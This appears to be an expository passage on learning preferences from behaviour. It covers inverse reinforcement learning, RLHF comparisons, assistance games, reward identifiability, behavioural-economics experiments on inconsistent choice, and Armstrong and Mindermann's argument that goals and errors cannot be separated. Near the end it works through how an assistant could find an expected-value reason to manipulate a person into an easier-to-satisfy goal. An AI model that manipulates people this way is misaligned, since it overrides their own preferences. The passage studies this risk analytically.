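*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, most of them attached to individual stretches of road. The function implicitly weighs travel time against things like distance, safety and road surface. A search algorithm then recommends the route with the highest total reward between two points. Learning rewards suits this task better than learning a policy, because the same rewards work for every destination, whereas a policy would have to cover each destination separately.

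The researchers report a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a person took. For cars worldwide, the old system, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns, matched 43% of trips. The new one matched 50%, a relative increase of 16%. The 24% is for scooters and mopeds, for which they had data only from certain regions. Neither figure measures whether travellers were happier with their routes. The trips also came from people using the app to navigate, so its earlier recommendations had probably influenced which routes they took.

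The fitted rewards can compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed, and the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The new model fixed this by putting a large positive reward on the gated stretch, because that made the recorded trips more likely. This is fine for recommending routes, but it would be wrong to read the reward as a preference. The researchers expect some of the learned rewards not to reflect what users prefer.

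They also compared different models of the chooser, using the same kind of reward function and car trips from nine metropolitan areas. Ramachandran and Amir's model, in which people make random errors at each turn but evaluate each turn as if they would drive perfectly afterwards, matched 49.9% of trips. The model from Ziebart and colleagues, which considers every possible route, matched 50.1%. A hybrid that considers all possible routes for the first ten steps and only the best path after that matched 50.3%. With differences this small, success at predicting routes is weak evidence about how drivers decide.

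### Learning from comparisons

People can also reveal preferences by judging options produced by someone else. Developers commonly train chatbots this way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For many questions, they show a person two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward function to these judgments so that it can score any answer, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

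The usual model of these judgements is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

This is the noisily rational formula for two options, with the score r(A) in place of the value of an action. Suppose β = 1, and people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Then A's score is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. A's score is therefore 2 higher than C's, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Developers can check predictions like this against further comparisons. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it still relies on the same assumption about people's preferences.

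When developers pool judgements from many people, disagreement between raters is another possible source of noise. If 73% of judgements favour A over B, every rater might find the choice close and slightly favour A, or 73 raters out of 100 might firmly prefer A while the other 27 firmly prefer B. A single reward function fitted to all the judgements gives A the same slight lead in both cases, so in the second case it misdescribes all 100 people.

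*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to four kinds of feedback: demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, correcting an attempt and pressing an emergency stop. Pressing stop counts as preferring that the robot stand still rather than carry on. As β grows, each response becomes an inequality requiring the chosen course of action to have at least as much total reward as the rejected one, much like the inequalities in Afriat's theorem.

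In a small simulated task, five demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than five responses of any other kind, because each demonstration implicitly rejects many alternatives at once. With unlimited responses, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations, because one can ask a person which of two bad outcomes is worse, which a good demonstrator never reveals.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

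In the methods described so far, a machine first learns a reward function and then acts on it as if it were correct. An assistance game combines the two stages. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and both try to maximise the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward function. The machine has a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which it updates by observing what the person does.

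Uncertainty about what is good for a person gives the machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to bring Franz an afternoon coffee. It assigns a 60% chance that the coffee is worth +10 to him and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because he has been sleeping badly. Bringing the coffee without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks and Franz answers correctly, it brings the coffee only when he is better off with it, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

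The advantage of asking depends on how reliable Franz's answer is. If he answers correctly with probability q, following his answer is worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which exceeds 2 only if q is above 0.6. Below that, the assistant expects to serve Franz better by ignoring what he says. The benefit also disappears if the assistant becomes certain of his reward function, rightly or wrongly. So an assistance game encourages deference only while the assistant is uncertain and considers the person a good enough judge.

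The person may also behave differently once the machine is learning from them. Somebody teaching a robot to make coffee might slow down or deliberately show it an unusual case. An observer who assumed ordinary efficient behaviour would misread these actions.

### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

A reward function is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would single it out. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable from behaviour, even when people optimise perfectly or follow the noisily rational formula exactly. The ambiguity is much worse if people may be irrational in unknown ways.

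As with utility functions, the scale and zero point of rewards are arbitrary. Behaviour stays the same if one doubles every reward (and halves β, for a noisily rational person) or adds the same constant to every option in a choice. Adding a positive constant for every minute can change behaviour, because it makes long walks more attractive relative to short ones. For a perfect optimiser, setting every reward to zero also fits any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. The noisily rational model rules this out for anyone whose choices aren't random, because it predicts that a person with no preferences would choose at random.

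Reward shaping is harder to spot. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed that one can add rewards for reaching certain situations and take them away again on leaving, without affecting behaviour. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, the altered reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of h(s′)) − h(s).

Here s′ is the next situation, h is any function that assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward that comes one step later.

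Suppose Franz's office now has two doors. The north door leads to Starbucks through the park in six minutes, and the south door leads there along the street in four. He cares only about time, so the routes are worth −6 and −4. A second reward function adds 5 for taking the north door and subtracts 5 for leaving the park. With γ = 1, the totals are still −6 and −4, so both reward functions predict that he takes the south door, and we cannot tell them apart from any record of his walks.

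Now suppose building work diverts the north door onto a road that avoids the park but still takes six minutes. The original function still gives −6 for the north door and −4 for the other. The altered one gives −1 for the north door, because Franz collects the 5 and never has to give it back, so it predicts that he changes doors. The two reward functions fit his behaviour equally well before the building work, but they make opposite predictions after it.

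Shaping also affects welfare comparisons. Under the altered function, the value of being in any situation s drops by h(s), so Franz appears 5 worse off in the park than under the original function. Since h can be any function, we can't tell from his walks alone whether he is better off starting from the park or from the office. An economist who wants to know whether a reform moves people into better situations needs a further assumption.

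The usual remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the value of giving up the story at zero and measured everything else against it. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions elsewhere. In their extreme example, the reward for each action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it. With β = 1, Franz's 73% and 27% would become rewards of −0.31 and −1.31, which reproduce his choices exactly but contain no information beyond those percentages.

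Watching the same person in different environments is more informative. Franz's choice of door after the building work would show which of the two reward functions was wrong. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Larian and colleagues show that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave an ambiguity that feedback from another removes. In their simulations, one teacher first chose informative environments and then chose what to ask in each, while another spread the same number of questions evenly. The first teacher produced rewards that worked better in new environments.

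These results assume that the observer knows what the person expects to happen. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so they attribute the effects of any false belief to the reward function. When the goal is obvious, an observer can instead infer beliefs from choices. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

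An observer who knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs may still be unable to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that always chooses the treatment it expects to be best for the patient. The observer can see how well each treatment works and what each patient's blood pressure is. If patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the observer may be unable to predict which treatment the system will choose, because two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit all the earlier data and favour different treatments. The same difficulty would arise with a doctor.

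How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the rewards are used. For recommending routes on roads that people already drive, any of the equivalent reward functions will do, since they all rank the routes the same way. By contrast, Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car that learns its rewards in a city and then has to drive in the countryside, where other traffic behaves differently. If its rewards encode facts about city traffic as if they were preferences, it may drive badly there, even if those rewards explained city drivers' behaviour well.

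## Experiments in which people's choices conflict

The supermarket customers in Chen and colleagues' study came fairly close to maximising a utility function, but ordinary shopping is rarely a hard test of consistency. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have devised harder tests, looking for sets of questions that many people answer in ways no single utility function can explain. These experiments are the main evidence against the first premise, that choices come from roughly coherent preferences.

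### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a thought experiment with enormous prizes. One can picture it as a draw from 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–89 | Balls 90–99 | Ball 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Many take A because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed fortune. Many of the same people take D because its prize is five times as large as C's, and its 10% chance of winning feels much like C's 11%.

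No expected utility maximiser can strictly prefer both A and D. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.89u(100) + 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers u assigns, so even a sharply curved utility function, which represents an extreme dislike of risk, cannot explain the choices. The choices break the independence axiom. Within each question, both options pay the same on balls 1–89, so those balls should not affect the choice. On the other eleven balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

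In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller prizes, whose results appear in MathWorld's *Allais Paradox*. In the first question, 82% of people chose a sure 2,400 over a gamble that paid 2,500 on 33 balls, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. When the experimenters replaced the 2,400 that both options paid on those 66 balls with nothing, 83% chose the option that could pay 2,500. Random errors do not explain this well. The difference in expected utility between the safer and the riskier option is the same in both questions, so the noisily rational formula predicts the same share of safe choices in each.

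How often the paradox appears depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments (their preprint lists results for 83) and judged the finding fragile. When John Conlisk put a dollar version of Allais's questions to 236 people in 1989, 44% chose A and D, and 7% made the opposite switch, to B and C. When he presented the same gambles as a series of steps to 212 other people, only 11% chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C. In a laboratory experiment with small real prizes, only 6 of 74 students violated expected utility in either direction.

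Raising the stakes does not make people more consistent, however. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical*, found more deviations from expected utility as the prizes grew. People who choose B and C also break the independence axiom. In one real-money experiment listed by Blavatskyy and colleagues, 56% of participants chose B and C, and only 41% were consistent with expected utility. The direction of the violations varies between experiments, but expected utility is still a poor description of people who choose B and C.

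### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Asking people for prices instead of choices can also reverse their apparent preferences. A 1979 experiment used two bets, each worth about $3.85 on average. The safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Many people choose the safer bet but demand more money to sell the long shot.

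The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Of their 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they chose the safer bet of a pair.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result came from poor incentives or some other flaw in the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tried to make it disappear. Without real stakes, people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. With real money, the figure rose to 70%. People who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 11% of the time without real stakes and 13% with real money. One would not expect such a large difference between the two groups if people were simply making random mistakes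 when naming prices.

A reversal violates transitivity only if the person's stated prices are accurate. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If those prices are accurate, this person prefers the long shot to $4, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested the prices by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sure amount between the two prices. Only about 10% of the reversals were real cycles. Most occurred because people overpriced the long shot, naming a high price for it but then choosing a smaller sure amount instead.

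So most reversals break the axioms' unstated assumption that different ways of asking about a preference will get the same answer. Psychologists call this assumption procedure invariance. A plausible explanation of the overpricing is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they have to name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they have to choose. An economist would then conclude from prices alone that people prefer long shots, and from choices alone that they prefer the opposite.

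### Frames and anchors

A frame is a way of presenting options that affects which one people choose without changing the options themselves. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. The researchers described the same programmes to another group by the number of people who would die. Only 22% of that group chose the sure option, which was now described as 400 people dying.

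Readers may not take the two descriptions as quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, so someone might take it to mean that at least 200 will live. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that such effects remain when the descriptions include the missing information. Careless answers alone can't explain the effects either, since people who answered at random would split evenly under both descriptions.

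Framing undermines a more basic assumption of the model than the Allais choices do. An analyst can apply any axiom only if a person's preferences depend on outcomes and not on the words used to describe them. The choices would be consistent if "200 saved" and "400 dead" counted as different outcomes, but by Broome's test they differ only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Few people would defend that preference, since the same 200 people survive in both cases.

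Irrelevant numbers can affect how much people are willing to pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a box of chocolates and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that could commit them to buying. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

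Yet nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness. An arbitrary number, or anchor, can set the overall level of a person's valuations, but the person then values similar things in a sensible order. This is a problem for revealed preference tests, because someone could buy less when prices rise and satisfy GARP perfectly even though an irrelevant number had set how much they were willing to spend.

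Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak anchoring for both ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much money they wanted for listening to an annoying sound. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect overall. Anchors probably do move valuations, but the threefold gap for the keyboard is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

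### Choosing in circles

Transitivity seems the hardest axiom to give up, and Tversky tried to show in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that people violate it predictably. He used five gambles, each of which offered a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly better chance of winning it:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
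| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as a shaded part of a circle, which made the chances in neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky expected people to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But he expected them to choose e over a, because e's chance of winning was obviously higher. He selected eight students who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session and gave them each pair 20 times. Six of them mostly followed the predicted cycle.

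Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers had typically looked at which option a person chose more than half the time. Majorities can form a circle even if the person has a transitive ranking on every occasion. Suppose Franz's taste in drinks varies, and each of these rankings holds on a third of days:

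- cappuccino, tea, juice
- tea, juice, cappuccino
- juice, cappuccino, tea

He then chooses cappuccino over tea, tea over juice, and juice over cappuccino, each on two days out of three.

Varying transitive rankings can produce such a circle only up to a limit. A transitive ranking without ties can agree with at most two of the three statements "cappuccino over tea", "tea over juice" and "juice over cappuccino". So however Franz's rankings vary, the frequencies of these three choices can add up to at most 2. Frequencies of 75% each would add up to 2.25, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues applied conditions of this kind to earlier data and to 18 new participants who chose among updated versions of Tversky's gambles. Almost everyone's choices were consistent with varying transitive preferences. This was not a trivial result, because with five options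 only about 5% of possible combinations of choice frequencies pass the test.

Tversky's circles may therefore be rarer than his experiment suggested, and the way he selected participants makes the experiment a poor basis for estimating how common they are. But the coherent agent model still fails even if transitivity is saved this way. If Franz has three rankings, an observer cannot assign him one utility function over drinks, or tell from his average choices which ranking should count.

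### Choosing between today and later

Conflicts also arise when people make the same choice at different distances in time. Let u₀ be the utility a person gets today, u₁ tomorrow's and so on. A common model of present bias gives everything after today an extra weight φ, a number below 1:

value today = u₀ + φ × (γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …)

Here γ is the ordinary discount factor, with each step lasting a day. The economist David Laibson popularized this formula in 1997. Economists usually write β instead of φ, but here β is the rationality parameter.

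Let φ = 0.7 and γ = 1, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. Given a choice between $100 today, worth 100, and $120 tomorrow, worth 0.7 × 120 = 84, the person takes the $100. Given a choice between $100 in 30 days, worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, and $120 in 31 days, worth 0.7 × 120 = 84, they prefer the $120. But on day 30 the $100 is available immediately, so they will want to take it instead.

Ordinary discounting (φ = 1) cannot produce this switch. The choice for today depends on whether 100 exceeds 120γ. Moving both payments 30 days into the future multiplies both values by γ³⁰, which doesn't change their order.

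In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had students divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between an earlier and a later date. When the earlier date arrived, the students could decide again, and they gave themselves about 9% less work for that day than they had planned. Their decisions implied a φ of about 0.9 for work and close to 1 for money. The difference may be partly because people can borrow, save or spend money at other times, so they need not enjoy a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who takes $100 today over $120 tomorrow may also doubt that the experimenter will pay the $120.

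Present bias does not violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on any single day. The person in the example has a coherent ranking today and a conflicting but equally coherent ranking on day 30. An observer who fits one reward function with constant discounting has to treat one of these choices as noise, but an observer who looks for present bias can easily add φ to the model.

### Patterns of risk without any risk

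Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, from 1979, explains many conflicting choices with a few regularities. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, published in 2020, reports a study in which a team led by Kai Ruggeri put the original questions to people in 19 countries. Most of the original results replicated, with somewhat smaller effects. Researchers now dispute whether such choices express people's attitudes to risk or their difficulty in working out what a gamble is worth.

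Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. Participants saw 100 boxes containing, for example, $25 in each of 10 boxes and nothing in the rest. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one random box. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is always $2.50. Anyone who valued this mirror at any other amount was making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

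People valued lotteries and mirrors similarly. They overvalued a 10% chance of $25 and undervalued a 90% chance, and did the same with the corresponding mirrors. For losses, the pattern was reversed in both versions. By one measure, these distortions were 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who misvalued mirrors more also tended to misvalue lotteries more, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that the classic patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, are weak evidence of tastes for risk, and should not count in judging people's welfare.

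Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that the median person in the remaining 25% valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid out, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Another apparent sign of widespread confusion was that about 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance at least once, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

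Confused answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average. That is $10 too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and $10 too little for one worth $22.50, so careless participants will appear to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If the same people are careless with both lotteries and mirrors, their errors on the two will also be correlated.

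In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the conclusion depends on using medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory on every task in the main analysis. If six of ten people value a $2.50 mirror at $2.50, three at $7.50 and one at $0, the median is correct but the mean is $3.75, because most of the errors are too high. In Oprea's data, errors in the direction of prospect theory were about three times as common as errors in the opposite direction. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that participants improved as they went through them.

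Both descriptions of the data are accurate. The mean shows that people who value mirrors wrongly tend to err in a particular direction, and the median shows that at least half of the error-free group valued them almost correctly. The median seems more relevant to Oprea's larger claim. If lotteries produced these patterns mainly because they are hard to value, people who can value mirrors correctly should also value lotteries at their expected value. Random answers would also produce such lopsided errors on a scale where most of the available numbers are on one side of the right one.

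New experiments support the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) had 1,200 people choose between bags of tickets in a format modelled on Oprea's. A person who always chose the higher average payment would have taken the safer option half the time. Participants who answered every comprehension question correctly took it 81% of the time when there was risk and 49% when there was none. For participants who made errors, the figures were 75% and 58%. In their main experiment, people who had made comprehension errors about the riskless tasks often still treated those tasks as risky after being corrected. This suggests that Oprea's training questions may not have cleared up the confusion either.

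The economist Peter Wakker has a separate objection that would apply even if Oprea's results were beyond doubt. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented these patterns as rational or as unique to risk. They derived the patterns from general features of perception, such as our greater sensitivity to changes than to absolute levels. Finding the patterns in riskless choices therefore supports their account, and complexity may be part of the explanation rather than an alternative to it.

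Some of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that matters for a person's welfare, whereas Wakker uses it for whatever ranking the person's choices reveal. In Wakker's sense, someone who overvalues long shots has a preference for them, even if that preference rests on an error. Both economists think such choices can be poor guides to welfare. Wakker argues that this is why a good theory of the distortions is useful: it lets economists estimate and subtract them.

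### Noise, error and constructed preferences

Conflicting choices could come from random noise, from a systematic error around a stable preference, or from the lack of any settled preference before someone asks. All three can apply to the same person. With enough choices, an observer can average out noise but not a systematic error, which they could correct for if they knew its direction and size. If people form a preference only when asked about it, there may be no underlying preference to infer from their answers.

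Noise could explain some apparent conflicts between people's choices. In their main experiment, Bernheim and colleagues offered people a choice between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30, and 74% of choices went to the sure amount. They then cut the chance of winning to a fifth in both options, which should not change an expected utility maximiser's choice. The share choosing the safer option fell to 59%. Economists call this the common-ratio effect and often count it as a violation of the independence axiom. But cutting the probabilities also cuts the gap in expected utility to a fifth. Under the noisily rational formula, a share of 74% corresponds to β × gap = 1.05, and a fifth of that gives a share of 55%. This calculation is rough because it treats many people and questions as one, but it shows that noise could explain a drop of this size. Noise could not explain the Allais results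 as easily, because the gap in expected utility stays the same in those choices.

A direct way to measure noise is to repeat a question. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, gave people the same pairs of lotteries several times and found that they kept changing their answers. Neither the difficulty of the task nor the mental load explained this. People varied their choices more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chance of an extreme outcome, conflicted. Some may have been randomising on purpose, as one might alternate between two restaurants, which would not be an error.

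If people have a stable preference and make systematic errors, their choices should be biased in the same direction on every repetition, and the bias should shrink when they understand the options better. Choices in the riskless tasks fit this pattern, since fewer people chose as if there were risk when they were reminded that there was none. The same reminder could not show whether their choices between real lotteries were mistakes, because experimenters cannot look up a correct answer for those. Researchers can instead show people that two of their choices conflict and see which one they change.

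Slovic and other psychologists came to favour the view that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, using whatever method the question prompts. On this view, preference reversals happen because pricing and choosing lead people to use different methods, and neither reveals a truer preference. Coherent arbitrariness fits this view well, since people's valuations looked orderly only after an arbitrary number had set their level.

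Researchers could test whether people already had a preference by giving two groups different anchors or frames, then giving both the same information, experience of the options and time to think. If the groups still disagree, the anchors or frames probably helped create their preferences. If they converge, that is evidence that they already had the preference, but the shared experience may also have created it. Varying the kind of help would make the test stronger. An existing preference should emerge whether people taste a wine, read about it or discuss it with friends, whereas a constructed one is more likely to depend on which of these they did.

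## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

An observer who knew how people err could correct for their errors and recover what they want. But to learn from behaviour how people err, the observer has to tell mistakes apart from unusual goals. A student who offers more for a keyboard after writing down a high number is probably making a mistake. But the offers would look the same if the student enjoyed paying prices close to that number.

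In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that an observer could not infer someone's goals and errors together just by knowing what the person would do in every possible situation and favouring simple explanations, as scientists do. They proved part of this conclusion and argued informally for the rest.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

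A planner is everything that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their reasoning, habits and biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the resulting policy, then

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the person's policy π and wants to find their reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner p turns R into π.

Suppose Ines works in an office that offers tea and coffee, and she always takes tea. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

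| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes tea out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

An assistant who thinks Ines loves tea should bring her tea. If she hates tea and reliably picks what she hates, the assistant should bring coffee. If she has no goal and acts from habit, it doesn't matter which drink the assistant brings.

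The habit planner would produce the same behaviour if coffee were worth 1 to her and tea 0, or with any other rewards. The same reasoning proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The planner can ignore the rewards and output the policy.

More observations of Ines would not help. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and is 90% sure that she always takes the drink she prefers rather than always taking the other one. After seeing her take tea once, the observer should be 90% sure that she prefers it. The observer should be no more certain after seeing her take tea a thousand times, because a coffee lover who always takes the wrong drink would have made the same choices. The observer's confidence comes entirely from the initial assumption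 about her planner.

If a person is rational, an observer can remove much of the ambiguity about what they want by watching them in other environments. This doesn't work when the person may make mistakes, because a planner covers every environment. If Ines also takes tea at home, on trains and when coffee is free, her choices still fit a preference for coffee combined with a planner that always picks the worse drink.

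Even if people plan perfectly, unknown beliefs make it hard to infer what they want from their choices. Rawat and Rust calculate that in a problem with ten situations and two actions, 10 numbers describe how often the person takes each action, but describing the person's rewards, beliefs and discounting takes 211.

### How badly an assistant could do

This ambiguity would matter little if all the compatible reward functions recommended similar actions. To measure how much they differ, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, which is the value of the best policy under a reward function minus the value of the policy the assistant follows. They apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy π the assistant might follow,

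max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × [max over all policies π′ and all R of Regret(π′, R)].

So whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and tea is worth −1 to Ines and coffee 1. An assistant that always brings her tea has a regret of 2, the maximum. One that chooses by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 0 and has a regret of 1. No policy can guarantee a lower regret than this, because a policy's regret under any reward function and its regret under the exact reverse always add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. Here that difference is 2, so at least one of the two regrets must be 1 or more.

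Everitt and colleagues were studying machines whose reward signal might be corrupted. One referee in NIPS's 2018 reviews of the paper thought that applying their theorem to human preferences took little work, and recommended emphasising the paper's result about simplicity instead. That was good advice, because the theorem's bound describes the worst case when every reward function is possible, including ones in which Ines hates the drink she always chooses. Nobody who helps people in practice takes such possibilities seriously, so the important question is what justifies dismissing them.

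### A machine with two buttons and a switch

Armstrong illustrates the problem with a machine that we understand completely. It can press button 0 or button 1, and an outsider can press a third button, X. The machine presses button 0 until someone presses X. It then presses button 1 until someone presses X again, when it goes back to button 0. After a fixed number of turns, it shuts down. Armstrong considers three goals it might have:

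- It wants to press button 0, and X overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might.
- It wants to press button 1, and X releases it from an annoying social obligation.
- It wants to press button 0 at first, and each press of X changes which button it enjoys.

Suppose the machine runs for 100 turns and someone presses X once, after turn 30. The machine scores 30 if it wants button 0, 70 if it wants button 1, and 100 if X changes what it enjoys. A helpful outsider should never press X in the first case and should press it immediately in the second. In the third case, pressing X makes no difference. We know the machine's entire program, but we cannot tell from it which case is right.

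A reader of the original post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, objected that the machine may have no values. A retractable pen starts or stops leaving marks when someone presses a button, and nobody asks what the pen wants. Armstrong asked in reply what would make the framework apply, since random considerations also sway many human values. The reader is probably right about the machine, but this makes the problem worse. If we can fit a reward function to a pen, fitting one to a person does not show that the person has that goal, or any goal.

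Drugs, threats and advertising can all act on people as X acts on the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that this could give an assistant a reason to manipulate someone. Suppose a person left alone would score 50 by their own goals. The assistant could change their behaviour so that they score 100 by a new goal and 49.9 by the old one. If the assistant gives a 1% chance to the idea that the new behaviour expresses what the person really wants, manipulation has an expected value of

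0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9 ≈ 50.4,

which is slightly better than leaving the person alone. The assistant does not have to believe that manipulated people want what they do. It only has to consider this possible and find a new goal that is easy to satisfy.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and Occam's razor tells them to prefer the simplest. One might hope that "Ines likes tea" would win on these grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy π and are almost as short as any pair could be:

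- Habit: the planner follows π whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0.
- Obedience: the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- Reversed obedience: the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

They call these pairs degenerate. None of them would help an assistant improve anyone's life. Under obedience, for example, everything a person does is already perfect, so even losing their keys doesn't count as a mistake.

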